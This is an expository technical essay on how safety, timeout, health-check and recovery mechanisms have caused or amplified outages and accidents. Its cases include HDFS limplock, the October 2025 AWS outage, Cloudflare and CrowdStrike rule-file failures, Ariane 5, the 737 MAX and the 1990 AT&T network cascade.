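Slowing a machine exposes faults in recovery that shutting it down does not. When HDFS loses a machine, it re-creates the missing copies of data elsewhere, but each machine can work on only two copies at a time. If the destination is slow, those copies can occupy both slots. The controlling program times out and retries without cancelling the stuck copies, so there is no free slot for the new attempt. In one of Do's experiments, a recovery that normally took 7 minutes took 37 hours, and another machine failure during that time could have destroyed data permanently.

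Delay tests also have to run longer than shutdown tests. ZooKeeper, a system that keeps shared settings consistent across a cluster, needs only a majority of its machines to confirm an update. One slow machine made no difference in a test of about 30 seconds, but in a longer test, updates queued for the slow machine filled the leading machine's memory after about 100 seconds, and throughput fell from 90 requests a second to 3.

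A shorter delay can do more harm than a longer one. When a machine's network card ran at a thousandth of its normal speed, some systems performed better than they had at a hundredth, because they repeatedly lost their connection to the slow machine and worked without it for part of the time. A tester who tries only small delays and complete shutdowns can miss the most harmful range. Cassandra, a database that did well in the tests, took about twice as long to respond when a slow machine kept dropping out and rejoining, because it had to store and forward the updates that the machine had missed. Storing them also kept a backlog from building up in memory, so without this protection Cassandra might have fared as badly as ZooKeeper.

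*One-Size-Fits-None* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing pipeline that introduces many kinds of slow fault and measures their effects under different workloads.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a failure in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes three points at which a delay caused an automatic mechanism to disrupt working equipment. All times are Pacific.

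The first was in the automation that manages addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, monitors the load balancers that distribute traffic and writes plans for the DNS records. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before it starts applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

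Shortly before 11:48 PM, one Enactor became unusually slow. By the time it reached the main DynamoDB record, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. A second Enactor had just applied the newest plan and begun a clean-up that deletes very old plans. The clean-up deleted the plan the slow Enactor had applied, which removed every address from the record. The deletion also blocked all the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand, finishing at 2:25 AM. The failure required two Enactors working at once, so it was made possible by the redundancy meant to guard against losing one.

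The second point was a timeout in EC2, which rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through a check every few minutes. A server whose lease has run out receives no new virtual machines. The checks needed DynamoDB, so while it was down, leases expired on healthy servers whose existing virtual machines were running normally. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases that attempts timed out before finishing, then went back into the queue, and the software stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting the management hosts selectively, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease.

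The third was a health check. EC2 was now behind on sending out network settings, and some new virtual machines went into service before theirs arrived. Health checks on the load balancers failed, passed and failed again, although the equipment behind them was healthy, and each failure took capacity out of service. The constant changes overloaded the health-check system. Its checks then ran late, which triggered an automatic failover between availability zones (separate groups of data centers) and removed still more capacity.

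AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, all the healthy capacity returned, and AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors. The backlog of network settings did not clear until 10:36 AM, so for an hour the original fault was still present, but with failover off the errors had gone. Few real outages come so close to a measurement of D₀, the damage without the mechanism, and this one suggests that the failover was the main cause of this part of the outage. The comparison is imperfect because AWS dates the end of the whole load-balancer disruption to 2:09 PM, when it turned failover back on.

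The false alarms did further damage in services that acted on them. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks caused machines used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, to be terminated. EC2 still had trouble launching replacements, so Lambda was short of capacity until 11:27 AM.

AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race between the Enactors. It also announced a test suite for lease recovery and a limit on incoming work based on queue length.

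### Cloudflare, July 2019

A protection can also cause delay without removing anything. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its web application firewall compares requests with rules that describe known attacks. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains how one new rule took the service down worldwide for 27 minutes.

The rule contained a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. Part of it amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching program tried the many ways of dividing the text between the first two "anythings", one after another. Matching "x=x" took 23 steps. Two x's after the equals sign took 33 steps, three took 45, and twenty took 555. These counts fit n²+7n+15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign, so a thousand x's would take about a million steps.

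An engineer released the rule at 13:42 UTC. Cloudflare normally tries new software on its own staff and then on small groups of customers, but it exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The rule reached more than 180 cities within seconds. Usage of the processors that handled web traffic rose to nearly 100 percent. Visitors received error pages, and traffic fell by about 80 percent.

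The rule was supposed to run in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall blocks nothing but still evaluates the rule for each request. The outage happened because that evaluation used up the processors, not because the firewall blocked good requests. The automated tests had checked whether the rules caught attacks and let good requests through, but not how much processor time they used. Weeks earlier, a rewrite meant to reduce the firewall's processor use had mistakenly removed a safeguard that would have helped limit it.

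Other protections then slowed the repair. The team identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00, but staff couldn't log in normally because they log in through Cloudflare's own service, which was down. Some had also lost access because a security feature disables the credentials of people who rarely use the control panel. The team had to use an unfamiliar bypass and switched the firewall off at 14:07. Traffic was back to normal two minutes later, which again allows a direct comparison of the system with and without the mechanism.

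An in-line check can overload a service by becoming only ten times slower. Suppose a request needs 2 milliseconds of processor time, of which the check takes 0.2, and the processors are 60 percent busy. If the check becomes ten times slower, each request needs 3.8 milliseconds, and demand rises to 114 percent of capacity. The same calculation applies to any filter that shares processors with the service behind it. A filter that runs on separate machines, as some filters for AI models do, still adds its own delay to each reply.

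Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules, and planned to switch to a matching program with guaranteed limits on running time. Graham-Cumming also announced that Cloudflare would release ordinary rules in stages but would still release rules against active attacks worldwide immediately.

### Short and long timeouts

A slow machine does harm for as long as it stays in service, which is a reason to keep timeouts short. HDFS's 60-second timeout let one slow machine cripple a cluster. But every short timeout turns some ordinary delays into false trips, which do more harm when the system is busiest. *Understanding Real-World Timeout Problems in Cloud Server Systems* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2018) found timeout problems to be widespread in the 11 systems it studied. Both mistakes can occur in the same software. Do went through more than 5,000 Hadoop issue reports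 and found 38 about limplock and, in the same group of reports, 10 instances of servers wrongly marked as dead.

A common compromise is to remove a machine only after it misses several checks in a row. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 healthy machines every ten seconds and 1 percent of replies arrive late. If it removes a machine after one late reply, it makes about 86,000 false removals a day. If it waits for three in a row, and the delays are independent, it makes about nine, but it takes about 20 seconds longer to detect a dead machine. Delays are not independent during an overload, because a busy server that answers one check late will probably answer the next one late too. The compromise therefore works worst during an overload, which is also when false removals are most dangerous.

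Do suggests comparing machines with one another instead of using a fixed limit, so that when all of them are slow, a machine no slower than the rest stays in service. This has the same weakness as Hadoop's backup tasks, which never started when everything in a job was equally slow, so a fixed limit is still useful as a backstop.

Another approach is to shut down slow machines, because systems handle stopped machines well. Gunawi and colleagues see promise in this for disks that keep dropping out and returning, but list several objections. The algorithm may shut down healthy equipment, a sudden removal can trigger a lot of data copying, and a replacement will also be slow if the cause is heat or a weak power supply. At one site, some machines ran 10 to 20 percent slower than normal, and removing them would have reduced availability and risked losing data.

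Setting the timeout according to the action it triggers resolves much of the dispute. Sending new requests elsewhere for a minute does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it can follow a short delay. Terminating a machine or copying all its data should require a much longer wait and a second kind of evidence of failure.

### When too many machines appear sick

No timeout setting helps when the health-check system itself is at fault, as it was at AWS. The remedy is to limit how much capacity the checks can remove. Some load balancers ignore health checks and spread traffic over all machines once the share that appear healthy falls below a threshold.

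The reasoning is partly statistical. If each of ten servers has an independent 1 percent chance of being down, the chance that five or more are down together is about one in 40 million. When five fail their checks at once, a shared cause such as an overload, a network problem or a broken monitor is far more likely. Removing the servers doesn't help much in any of these cases.

The limit also has better consequences. If the ten servers were each 60 percent busy, removing five would raise the load on the others to 120 percent, and the whole service would fail. If the monitor keeps all ten, users notice nothing when the alarm is false, and about half of requests fail at the first attempt when the five really are dead. The limit does the most harm when the surviving servers could have carried the full load, so the threshold should depend on spare capacity.

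AWS chose a version of this remedy after the October outage. Its planned "velocity control" will cap the capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover between zones. In October, engineers turned the failover off by hand nearly three hours after the first alert.

Ignoring the checks is a form of failing open. It is acceptable because a request sent to a dead machine usually causes only an error or a delay. A machine that promptly returns wrong data is more dangerous, and a limit on removals would keep it in service.

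## Corruption: protections that act on wrong data

Safety mechanisms act on data, such as sensor readings, rule files, and copies saved for crash recovery. If the data are wrong, a mechanism can work as designed and still shut down healthy equipment or overwrite good records. Timeouts and health checks do little to prevent this, because wrong data usually arrive on time.

### A guidance unit that shut itself down

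The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the official inquiry, which Lions chaired.

The rocket carried two identical guidance units that measured its orientation and movement. Both ran all the time, and the main computer steered by the data from the active one. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby.

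Each unit also ran a program that aligned its instruments before launch. The program had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement from the older Ariane 4, where the extra running time allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown. Part of the program converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight the number exceeded that limit.

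The specification required a unit to report a failure after any such error, store a record of it and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then had no working unit to switch to. It also treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air separated its boosters.

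Both units ran the same program on nearly the same measurements, so one design mistake disabled both in a common-cause failure. Shutting down is a sensible response to a broken part, because the spare is probably intact. Lions attributes the shutdown rule to the Ariane program's habit of considering only random hardware faults, and writes that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, and the number that overflowed served no purpose in flight. D₀, the damage without the shutdown rule, was therefore probably zero.

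The engineers had found seven variables that could overflow. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80 percent. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the units' specification.

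Testing missed the mistake for a related reason. The project ran many simulated flights, including some with equipment failures, but used software models in place of the real guidance units. According to Lions, the project originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992. A ground test that fed a real unit simulated accelerations for the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the problem. It would not have needed an injected fault, because an ordinary flight was enough to trigger the shutdown.

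### Aircraft that trusted a bad sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowers the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) becomes too large. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

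On October 29, 2018, the left sensor of Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

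The Lion Air aircraft had flown from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor the evening before its crash. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail. The aircraft was harder to fly but landed safely. This is close to a measurement of D₀, because the sensor reading was still wrong but MCAS was disconnected.

In Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which reading is right, so a single bad one now disables the function. This is a good trade when the function is rarely needed. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000 and an aircraft needs MCAS equally rarely. A single sensor would activate MCAS falsely on one flight in 100,000. Two independent sensors that have to agree would do so only if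 both failed on the same flight, which would happen once in 10 billion flights. Sensor disagreement would keep MCAS off when it was needed on about two flights in 10 billion.

Airbus aircraft compare three sensors, but this can also fail. On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began to send brief false spikes. Some showed an angle of attack of more than 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2. The flight-control computers normally averaged two sensors and checked each against the median of all three. If one strayed from the median, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to current readings.

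This filter worked for a single short spike. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that it failed when a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers then accepted the false value, which indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and pitched it down. The aircraft lost nearly 700 feet, and a smaller plunge followed minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

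D₀ was again close to zero, since the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. However, the system had a far better record than it would have had without the filter. The Bureau knew of no other dive caused by this weakness in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The commands were also brief, so the pilots regained control within seconds, whereas MCAS could repeat its command for as long as the sensor reading stayed high.

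A vote among three sensors also depends on at most one being wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions during the climb from Bilbao. The computers rejected the correct sensor because it disagreed with the other two, and then forced the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. They later disabled the protection by switching off some of the air-data units.

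### Rule files that reached every machine

Security software needs new rules whenever attackers change their methods, so its makers release rules and settings much more often than new versions of the program, usually with less testing. Since July 2024, this practice has contributed to four large outages at three companies.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released new detection rules for Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on business computers. The rules came in a format with 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that applied them received only 20 values to compare. This mismatch had been harmless for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so Falcon never looked for a value there. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field, so Falcon read past the end of its list. Because Falcon ran inside the core of the operating system, the error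 crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's validation program passed the rule file because it was written to expect 21 values from Falcon. Falcon did not check the length of its list. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but rule files went to every machine at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again every time they started, before they could receive a corrected file, so staff had to repair them one by one.

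The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025, began in Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google service is authorized and within the customer's quota. On May 29, Google had added code for a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region, but no policy used the new check yet, so the faulty part never ran during the rollout. Two weeks later, someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it tried to read the missing values.

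Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new check in most places within about 40 minutes. The largest affected region needed nearly three hours to recover, and some products were impaired for longer. The failure affected dozens of cloud and office products. Service Control failed closed, so its crash blocked every request that depended on it, even though the services behind it were working. Google said it would redesign the system to fail open.

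Cloudflare had two outages of this kind within three weeks. The one on November 18, 2025, came from a file used to detect bots (automated visitors). The file lists the features that a machine-learning model should consider when it scores each request. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC to make its access controls more precise. The query that built the file then found each table twice, and the duplicates pushed the number of features, normally about 60, above a limit of 200.

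The limit was itself a protection against the software using too much memory. When the file exceeded it, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software had no code to handle the error and crashed, so visitors received error pages. A new file went to the whole network every five minutes so that the model could keep up with new bots. At first, only some database machines had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. An automated test detected the problem within about three minutes of the first errors in customers' traffic, but a correct file did not restore most traffic until 14:30. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019, when a single firewall rule had overloaded its processors.

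The same file did different damage in other parts of the network:

- The older version of the traffic software did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many legitimate visitors. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.
- The e-mail filter lost access to one of its sources on the reputation of senders. It caught spam less accurately for a while, but mail kept flowing, and Cloudflare reported no critical effect on customers.

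A system therefore has to do more than survive a bad file. Under customers' rules, a score of zero meant that a visitor was almost certainly a bot, but here the system had no information. Marking the score as missing would have let each customer decide whether to fail open or closed.

The December 5 outage began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Engineers turned off an internal testing tool because live traffic didn't need it, using a system that sends settings to every machine within seconds.

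Turning a rule off was a routine emergency measure, but the software engineer Arpit Bhayani notes that Cloudflare had never before used this kill switch on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. The older traffic software skipped the rule as intended, but then tried to read the result the rule would have produced, and the request failed with an error because there was none. Cloudflare (2025) says the affected customers accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic it served, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. Seventeen days earlier, Cloudflare had listed more global kill switches among its remedies for the November outage.

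In all four cases the protection mechanism caused the damage, since the machines and services behind it were healthy. The changes came from the companies' own staff or systems, which may explain why they received less scrutiny than outside data. One of Cloudflare's remedies after November was to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input.

If monitoring takes three minutes to detect damage, it cannot contain a bad file that spreads in seconds. Releasing files in stages allows time to detect the damage, but delays protection somewhat. Each machine can also keep its last working file and return to it when a new one fails. On November 18, machines doing this would have scored requests with a feature list that was minutes or hours old. They might have missed a few new bots, but websites would have stayed up. Cloudflare has since completed more than two quarters of work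 on resilience, including safer configuration changes, and says this work would have prevented both outages.

Falling back to the last file does not help if that file only appeared to work. CrowdStrike's mismatch was present for months before a rule triggered it, and Google's faulty code was present for two weeks before it caused a failure. Testers can find such dormant faults by injecting malformed files, with blank fields, duplicates or values in places that no real rule has used yet, and checking that the program rejects each one and keeps running.

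### Saving the damage along with the work

Many systems recover from crashes by restarting from a checkpoint, a periodically saved copy of their state. If a fault corrupts the state before the system saves it, the checkpoint preserves the corruption and the restarted program may crash again.

Frequent checkpoints make a program more likely to save corrupted state before it crashes. If a program takes a checkpoint every τ minutes and crashes L minutes after a fault corrupts its state, the chance that a checkpoint falls in between is L/τ when L is shorter than τ. With a delay of one minute, checkpoints every ten minutes save corrupted state in 10 percent of crashes, checkpoints every two minutes do so in 50 percent, and checkpoints every minute or more often always do. But if the last checkpoint is clean, a crash loses half an interval of work on average, so frequent checkpoints reduce the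 loss. Keeping several old checkpoints helps, but someone then has to determine which are clean.

Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, measured how often this happens. They wanted the operating system to recover any program from a crash without the user noticing. This requires saving the program's state before each output the user can see, because otherwise the restarted program might contradict what it has already shown. But to survive a bug, the system must not save anything after the bug has corrupted the state. If the program displays something between the fault and the crash, the system cannot meet both requirements.

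The researchers planted seven kinds of fault in a text editor, nvi, and a database, Postgres, and collected about 50 crashes for each kind. In 37 percent of the nvi crashes and 33 percent of the Postgres crashes, the system had saved a checkpoint of the program's state after the fault took effect. When the researchers restarted the programs with the fault switched off, recovery failed in exactly these cases. The share depended heavily on the kind of fault. Flipping a bit in the program's main memory area led to a corrupted checkpoint in 83 percent of nvi crashes and 92 percent of Postgres crashes. Off-by-one errors, in which a loop runs once too often, led to one in 24 percent of nvi crashes and no Postgres crashes.

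Planted faults that disappear on restart are also easier to recover from than most real bugs. In three other programs (Apache, GNOME and MySQL), only 5 to 15 percent of reported bugs depended on chance events such as timing. The rest recur whenever the program repeats the same steps, so even a perfect checkpoint does not help. Recovery can therefore succeed in at most 65 percent of 15 percent of crashes caused by the program's own bugs, or about 10 percent. Lowell and colleagues acknowledge that it is questionable to apply bug statistics from three programs to two others. Recovery worked much better for faults in the operating system, failing in 15 percent of crashes for nvi and 3 percent for Postgres, because most of these faults stopped the machine before they reached the program's data.

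Further experiments on nvi, Postgres and a spreadsheet program compared this general-purpose method with the programs' own recovery features, such as nvi's automatic saving. These features save only selected data, and save it less often. They saved corrupted state in 1 to 19 percent of faulty runs, depending on the program, compared with 27 to 41 percent for the general-purpose method. When the general-purpose method saved everything but only as often as the program did, it saved corrupted state in 3 to 27 percent of faulty runs. So most of the difference came from how often the system saved, as the formula would suggest.

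A corrupted checkpoint usually just fails to help, because a program without checkpoints would have lost its work anyway. It does harm when it overwrites an older copy that was still good. For example, a backup that replaces yesterday's intact file with today's corrupted one leaves the user worse off than if no backup had run that night.

### Replicas that copy the wrong version

Large databases keep copies, or replicas, of the same data on several machines. If one copy is wrong, the system can in principle repair it from the others. In *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance* (2017), Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues tested whether eight widely used storage systems did so. They ran each system on three machines with its safest settings and placed a layer of software between the system and the disk on one machine. In each run, this layer introduced one fault. It returned a block of zeros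 or random junk, reported an error or a full disk, or, in three of the systems, flipped one bit. The researchers then read or updated a record and observed the result.

With two intact copies available, no single fault should have affected users. The number of systems in which at least one fault did so was:

| Effect on users | Systems affected, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Database unavailable for reading, writing or both | 5 |
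| Loss of data | 5 |
| Wrong data returned without warning | 3 |
| Queries that failed even after retries | 3 |

In some of these cases the system lacked a check, but in others the repair procedure spread the damage. When the database Cassandra reads a record, it compares the copies and repairs any that differ. It keeps the copy with the latest timestamp or, if the timestamps are equal, the value that comes last in alphabetical order. When the researchers corrupted one copy with zeros, the correct value came later in the order, so Cassandra repaired the bad copy. When they corrupted it with junk that came later than the correct value, Cassandra returned the junk to the user and wrote it over the two good copies. A majority vote would have chosen the correct value both times.

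Kafka, which stores streams of messages in a log, checks every message for damage. The check worked, but Kafka's response to a failed check could delete intact messages. If a machine loses power while writing, the last message in the log may be incomplete, so Kafka deletes any message that fails the check and everything after it. This is safe after a power cut, because Kafka has not yet confirmed the incomplete message to the sender. But when the disk damages an old message, the same rule also deletes the intact, confirmed messages that follow it. If this happened on the leading machine, that machine remained the leader and instructed the others to delete the same messages. The others either deleted them, which made the loss permanent, or crashed, which stopped all writing.

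Ganesan and colleagues found this confusion between crashes and corruption in five of the eight systems. MongoDB and LogCabin, two other storage systems, limited its effects by preventing a machine that had discarded part of its log from becoming the leader. The machine instead fetched the missing entries from one that still had them. This rule makes a drastic local response much less dangerous, because the machine can harm only its own copy. But both systems crashed on other kinds of corruption that they could have repaired from a replica.

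Adding another check sometimes prevented recovery. Some file systems, such as ZFS, verify data themselves and return an error when a block is corrupt. ZooKeeper and LogCabin could recover from some corrupt blocks that they detected on their own, but crashed when the file system returned an error for the same corruption.

The size of the injected fault also mattered. Redis, an in-memory database, records which of its numbered databases each change belongs to. When the researchers replaced the whole block containing this number with junk, the leading machine crashed. When they flipped a single bit in the number, Redis silently applied all later changes to the wrong database. Testers who inject only large corruptions will mostly see crashes and may wrongly conclude that the system always detects bad data.

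The experiments show that these failures were possible, but they didn't measure how often the failures occur in practice. The team tested versions from around 2016 with simple workloads, and developers have since fixed some of the problems. Storage corruption is common enough to matter at scale. Ganesan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1.53 million disks in which more than 400,000 blocks failed their checks over 41 months.

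### Processors that miscalculate

All these checks depend on the processor running them to calculate correctly. In 2021, Google and Meta (then Facebook) both reported that some processors in their data centers did not. These processors passed the usual tests and ran most programs normally, but gave wrong results for particular operations without warning. Google estimated a few faulty cores (the units in a processor that execute programs) per several thousand machines. Meta found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

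In one of Meta's cases, files disappeared while a program was decompressing them. The program calculated each file's size first and skipped any file of size zero. One core computed 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, so the check for empty files discarded files that had contents.

In one of Google's cases, a core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and exactly reversed it when decrypting. A program that tested the encryption by decrypting the result on the same core would have recovered the original text and reported success. The data was unreadable on any other machine, and decrypting it on a different core would have revealed the mistake.

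Later surveys suggest that the problem is rare per processor but common in large systems. Alibaba, which tested more than a million processors, reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in 10,000 produced silent errors. If the faulty ones stayed in service, a job on 1,000 randomly chosen processors would have a 30 percent chance of including at least one, and a job on 10,000 would have a 97 percent chance. Training a large AI model is a job of this size, although it runs mainly on graphics processors, for which the rate may differ. In 2024, training of Meta's Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 6 of those interruptions to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any errors nobody noticed.

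A well-established defense is to run the same program on two cores in step and continuously compare their results, much as Bell's telephone exchange did. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this for a fast modern core takes more than twice the chip area and power. A design that needs less of both uses several small cores to repeat the fast core's work in segments, using a log of the data it read and wrote. Earlier versions of this design checked ordinary programs but skipped the operating system, which contains many of a computer's other protections, including memory-error handlers and the timers that reset a stuck system. In nearly all the tests with typical embedded software, this omission left coverage of hardware faults below 90 percent.

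When the researchers extended the same method to the operating system, the checker became a source of failure. The operating system accounted for only about 5 percent of computing time, but checking it nearly doubled the average running time. In some cases the machine stopped altogether, although no hardware fault had occurred. The fast core paused because the log was full, and the small cores could not empty the log because they were waiting for a resource that the fast core had locked. Wang and colleagues resolved this by making a small core stop waiting and finish checking first, which frees the log. They also reduced how much data the cores exchange, and the slowdown fell to about 2 percent.

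## Cascade: recovery and protection that spread a failure

When part of a system fails, recovery usually restarts it, moves its work elsewhere or makes new copies of its data. These steps use capacity, and some also carry the original fault to healthy parts. If more parts fail as a result, they trigger more recovery, and the loop can continue until every part has failed.

Whether a cascade continues depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below one, a single failure leads on average to 1/(1−R) failures in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above one, failures can multiply until no working parts are left. A recovery mechanism that raises R from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the average incident five times as large, and a further rise to 1.1 can bring down the whole system. R also tends to rise with load, because busy parts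 have less spare capacity to take over the work of failed ones, so a fault that a system survives when load is light may bring it down at busier times.

### AT&T, January 1990

For nine hours on January 15, 1990, nearly half of the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, puts the number of blocked calls at over 50 million. The network had 114 large electronic switches, and no single switch was supposed to be able to bring it down.

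*AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's technical account. At about 2:30 PM, a switch in New York City had a minor hardware problem and began its normal recovery routine. For four to six seconds it took no new calls, and automatic messages signaled the connected switches not to send it any. Callers normally did not notice such a pause. When the New York switch was ready again, it began sending out calls, and the other switches treated the first call message as a sign that it was back in service.

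A processor in each receiving switch kept a map of which other switches were working. A software flaw left this processor vulnerable for several seconds while it updated the map. If two call messages from New York arrived less than a hundredth of a second apart during that time, they damaged its data, and the processor went out of service to restart. A duplicate processor took over, but it had the same flaw and failed when another close pair of messages arrived. The switch then lost its connection to the signaling network, which carries the messages that set up calls.

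Burke traces the flaw to one misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a program leave the block of code it is running. When a second message arrived too soon, the program should have skipped one step and then processed the message. The "break" made it skip the processing too, so later steps overwrote data the switch needed. Error-checking software detected the damage and shut the processor down.

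The cascade sustained itself because each recovery set up the next failure. A restarted switch released its backlog of calls in a burst, just as its neighbors were updating their maps. If a returning switch sends calls to 100 others, and each of them has more than a 1 percent chance of failing, each recovery causes more than one new failure on average (R > 1).

AT&T had loaded the flawed program into all 114 switches in mid-December, according to a trade-press report relayed by Neumann (1990) in *Cause of AT&T network failure*. The update was meant to improve protection by letting switches reach a backup signaling network faster. It had passed laboratory tests and a month of service, including the Christmas season.

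Standard repair procedures did not work, so engineers stabilized the network by suspending signaling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors. The next day they restored the old program. D₀, the damage without the mechanism, is easy to bound here because even losing the New York switch completely would have left 113 others working.

### Three ways for recovery to do harm

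This pattern has recurred in cloud services. In *Failure Recovery*, Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2013) examined major outages of the preceding years and concluded that recovery often amplified and prolonged failures. They sorted the cases into three classes.

**Resource contention** occurs when many parts recover at once and use up something they all need. In April 2011, a network outage cut off storage machines in Amazon's EC2 cloud from the machines holding copies of their data. The storage machines treated the copies as lost, and when the network returned, they all requested disk space for new ones. As a precaution, the system kept the old copies until their replacements were ready, so the disks filled up and many machines waited indefinitely for space.

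The damage also grew as it reached services built on this storage. About 13 percent of storage volumes stopped responding, but 41 percent of the databases that used this storage did. A database spreads its data over several volumes, partly to speed up recovery, and stops if any of them does. If volumes fail independently, the probability that a database with four volumes stops is 1−0.87⁴, or 43 percent, so an average of about four volumes per database would explain the difference.

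**Misguided admission control** occurs when a machine protects itself by refusing work and overloads the rest. In September 2009, Google took a few Gmail servers offline for routine maintenance. It had underestimated the load on its request routers, which direct users' requests to servers. Some routers became overloaded and redirected all their traffic to others, and within minutes every router was overloaded.

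Guo and colleagues recommend that an overloaded machine keep working at its normal rate and refuse only the excess. Suppose ten routers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 1,050 arrive each second. By refusing only the excess, the routers serve 1,000 and refuse 50, about 5 percent. If each overloaded router instead refuses everything, the load on the others rises until all ten have stopped.

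An outage of the internet telephone service Skype in December 2010 had the same cause. Some users' computers acted as "supernodes", which helped other users find one another. A bug crashed 20 percent of all Skype programs and removed 25 to 30 percent of the supernodes. The crashed programs restarted and contacted the remaining supernodes, which shut down to protect the computers they ran on.

Guo and colleagues analyze this case by drawing arrows between quantities. An arrow is positive if increasing the first quantity increases the second, and negative if it decreases the second. A loop corrects itself if it has an odd number of negative arrows and reinforces itself if it has an even number. While supernodes have room, disconnected users who try to connect succeed, so fewer remain disconnected. This loop has one negative arrow, so it corrects itself. Once connections exceed the supernodes'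 limit, more connections reduce the number of supernodes, which leaves more users disconnected. The loop now has two negative arrows, so it reinforces itself and the system begins to collapse.

**Misidentified failure scope** means recovery acts on the wrong part of the system. On February 29, 2012, a bug prevented new virtual machines from starting in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recovery software treated these failures as faults in the physical servers, shut the servers down and restarted their virtual machines on healthy servers. The same bug appeared there, and the software shut those servers down too.

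Facebook had an automatic system that replaced invalid settings in temporary storage with fresh ones from a database. In September 2010, a setting in the database was itself invalid, so machines kept requesting it and overloaded the database. They also treated each failed query as another invalid setting, so the requests continued even after engineers had corrected the database, until a complete shutdown stopped them.

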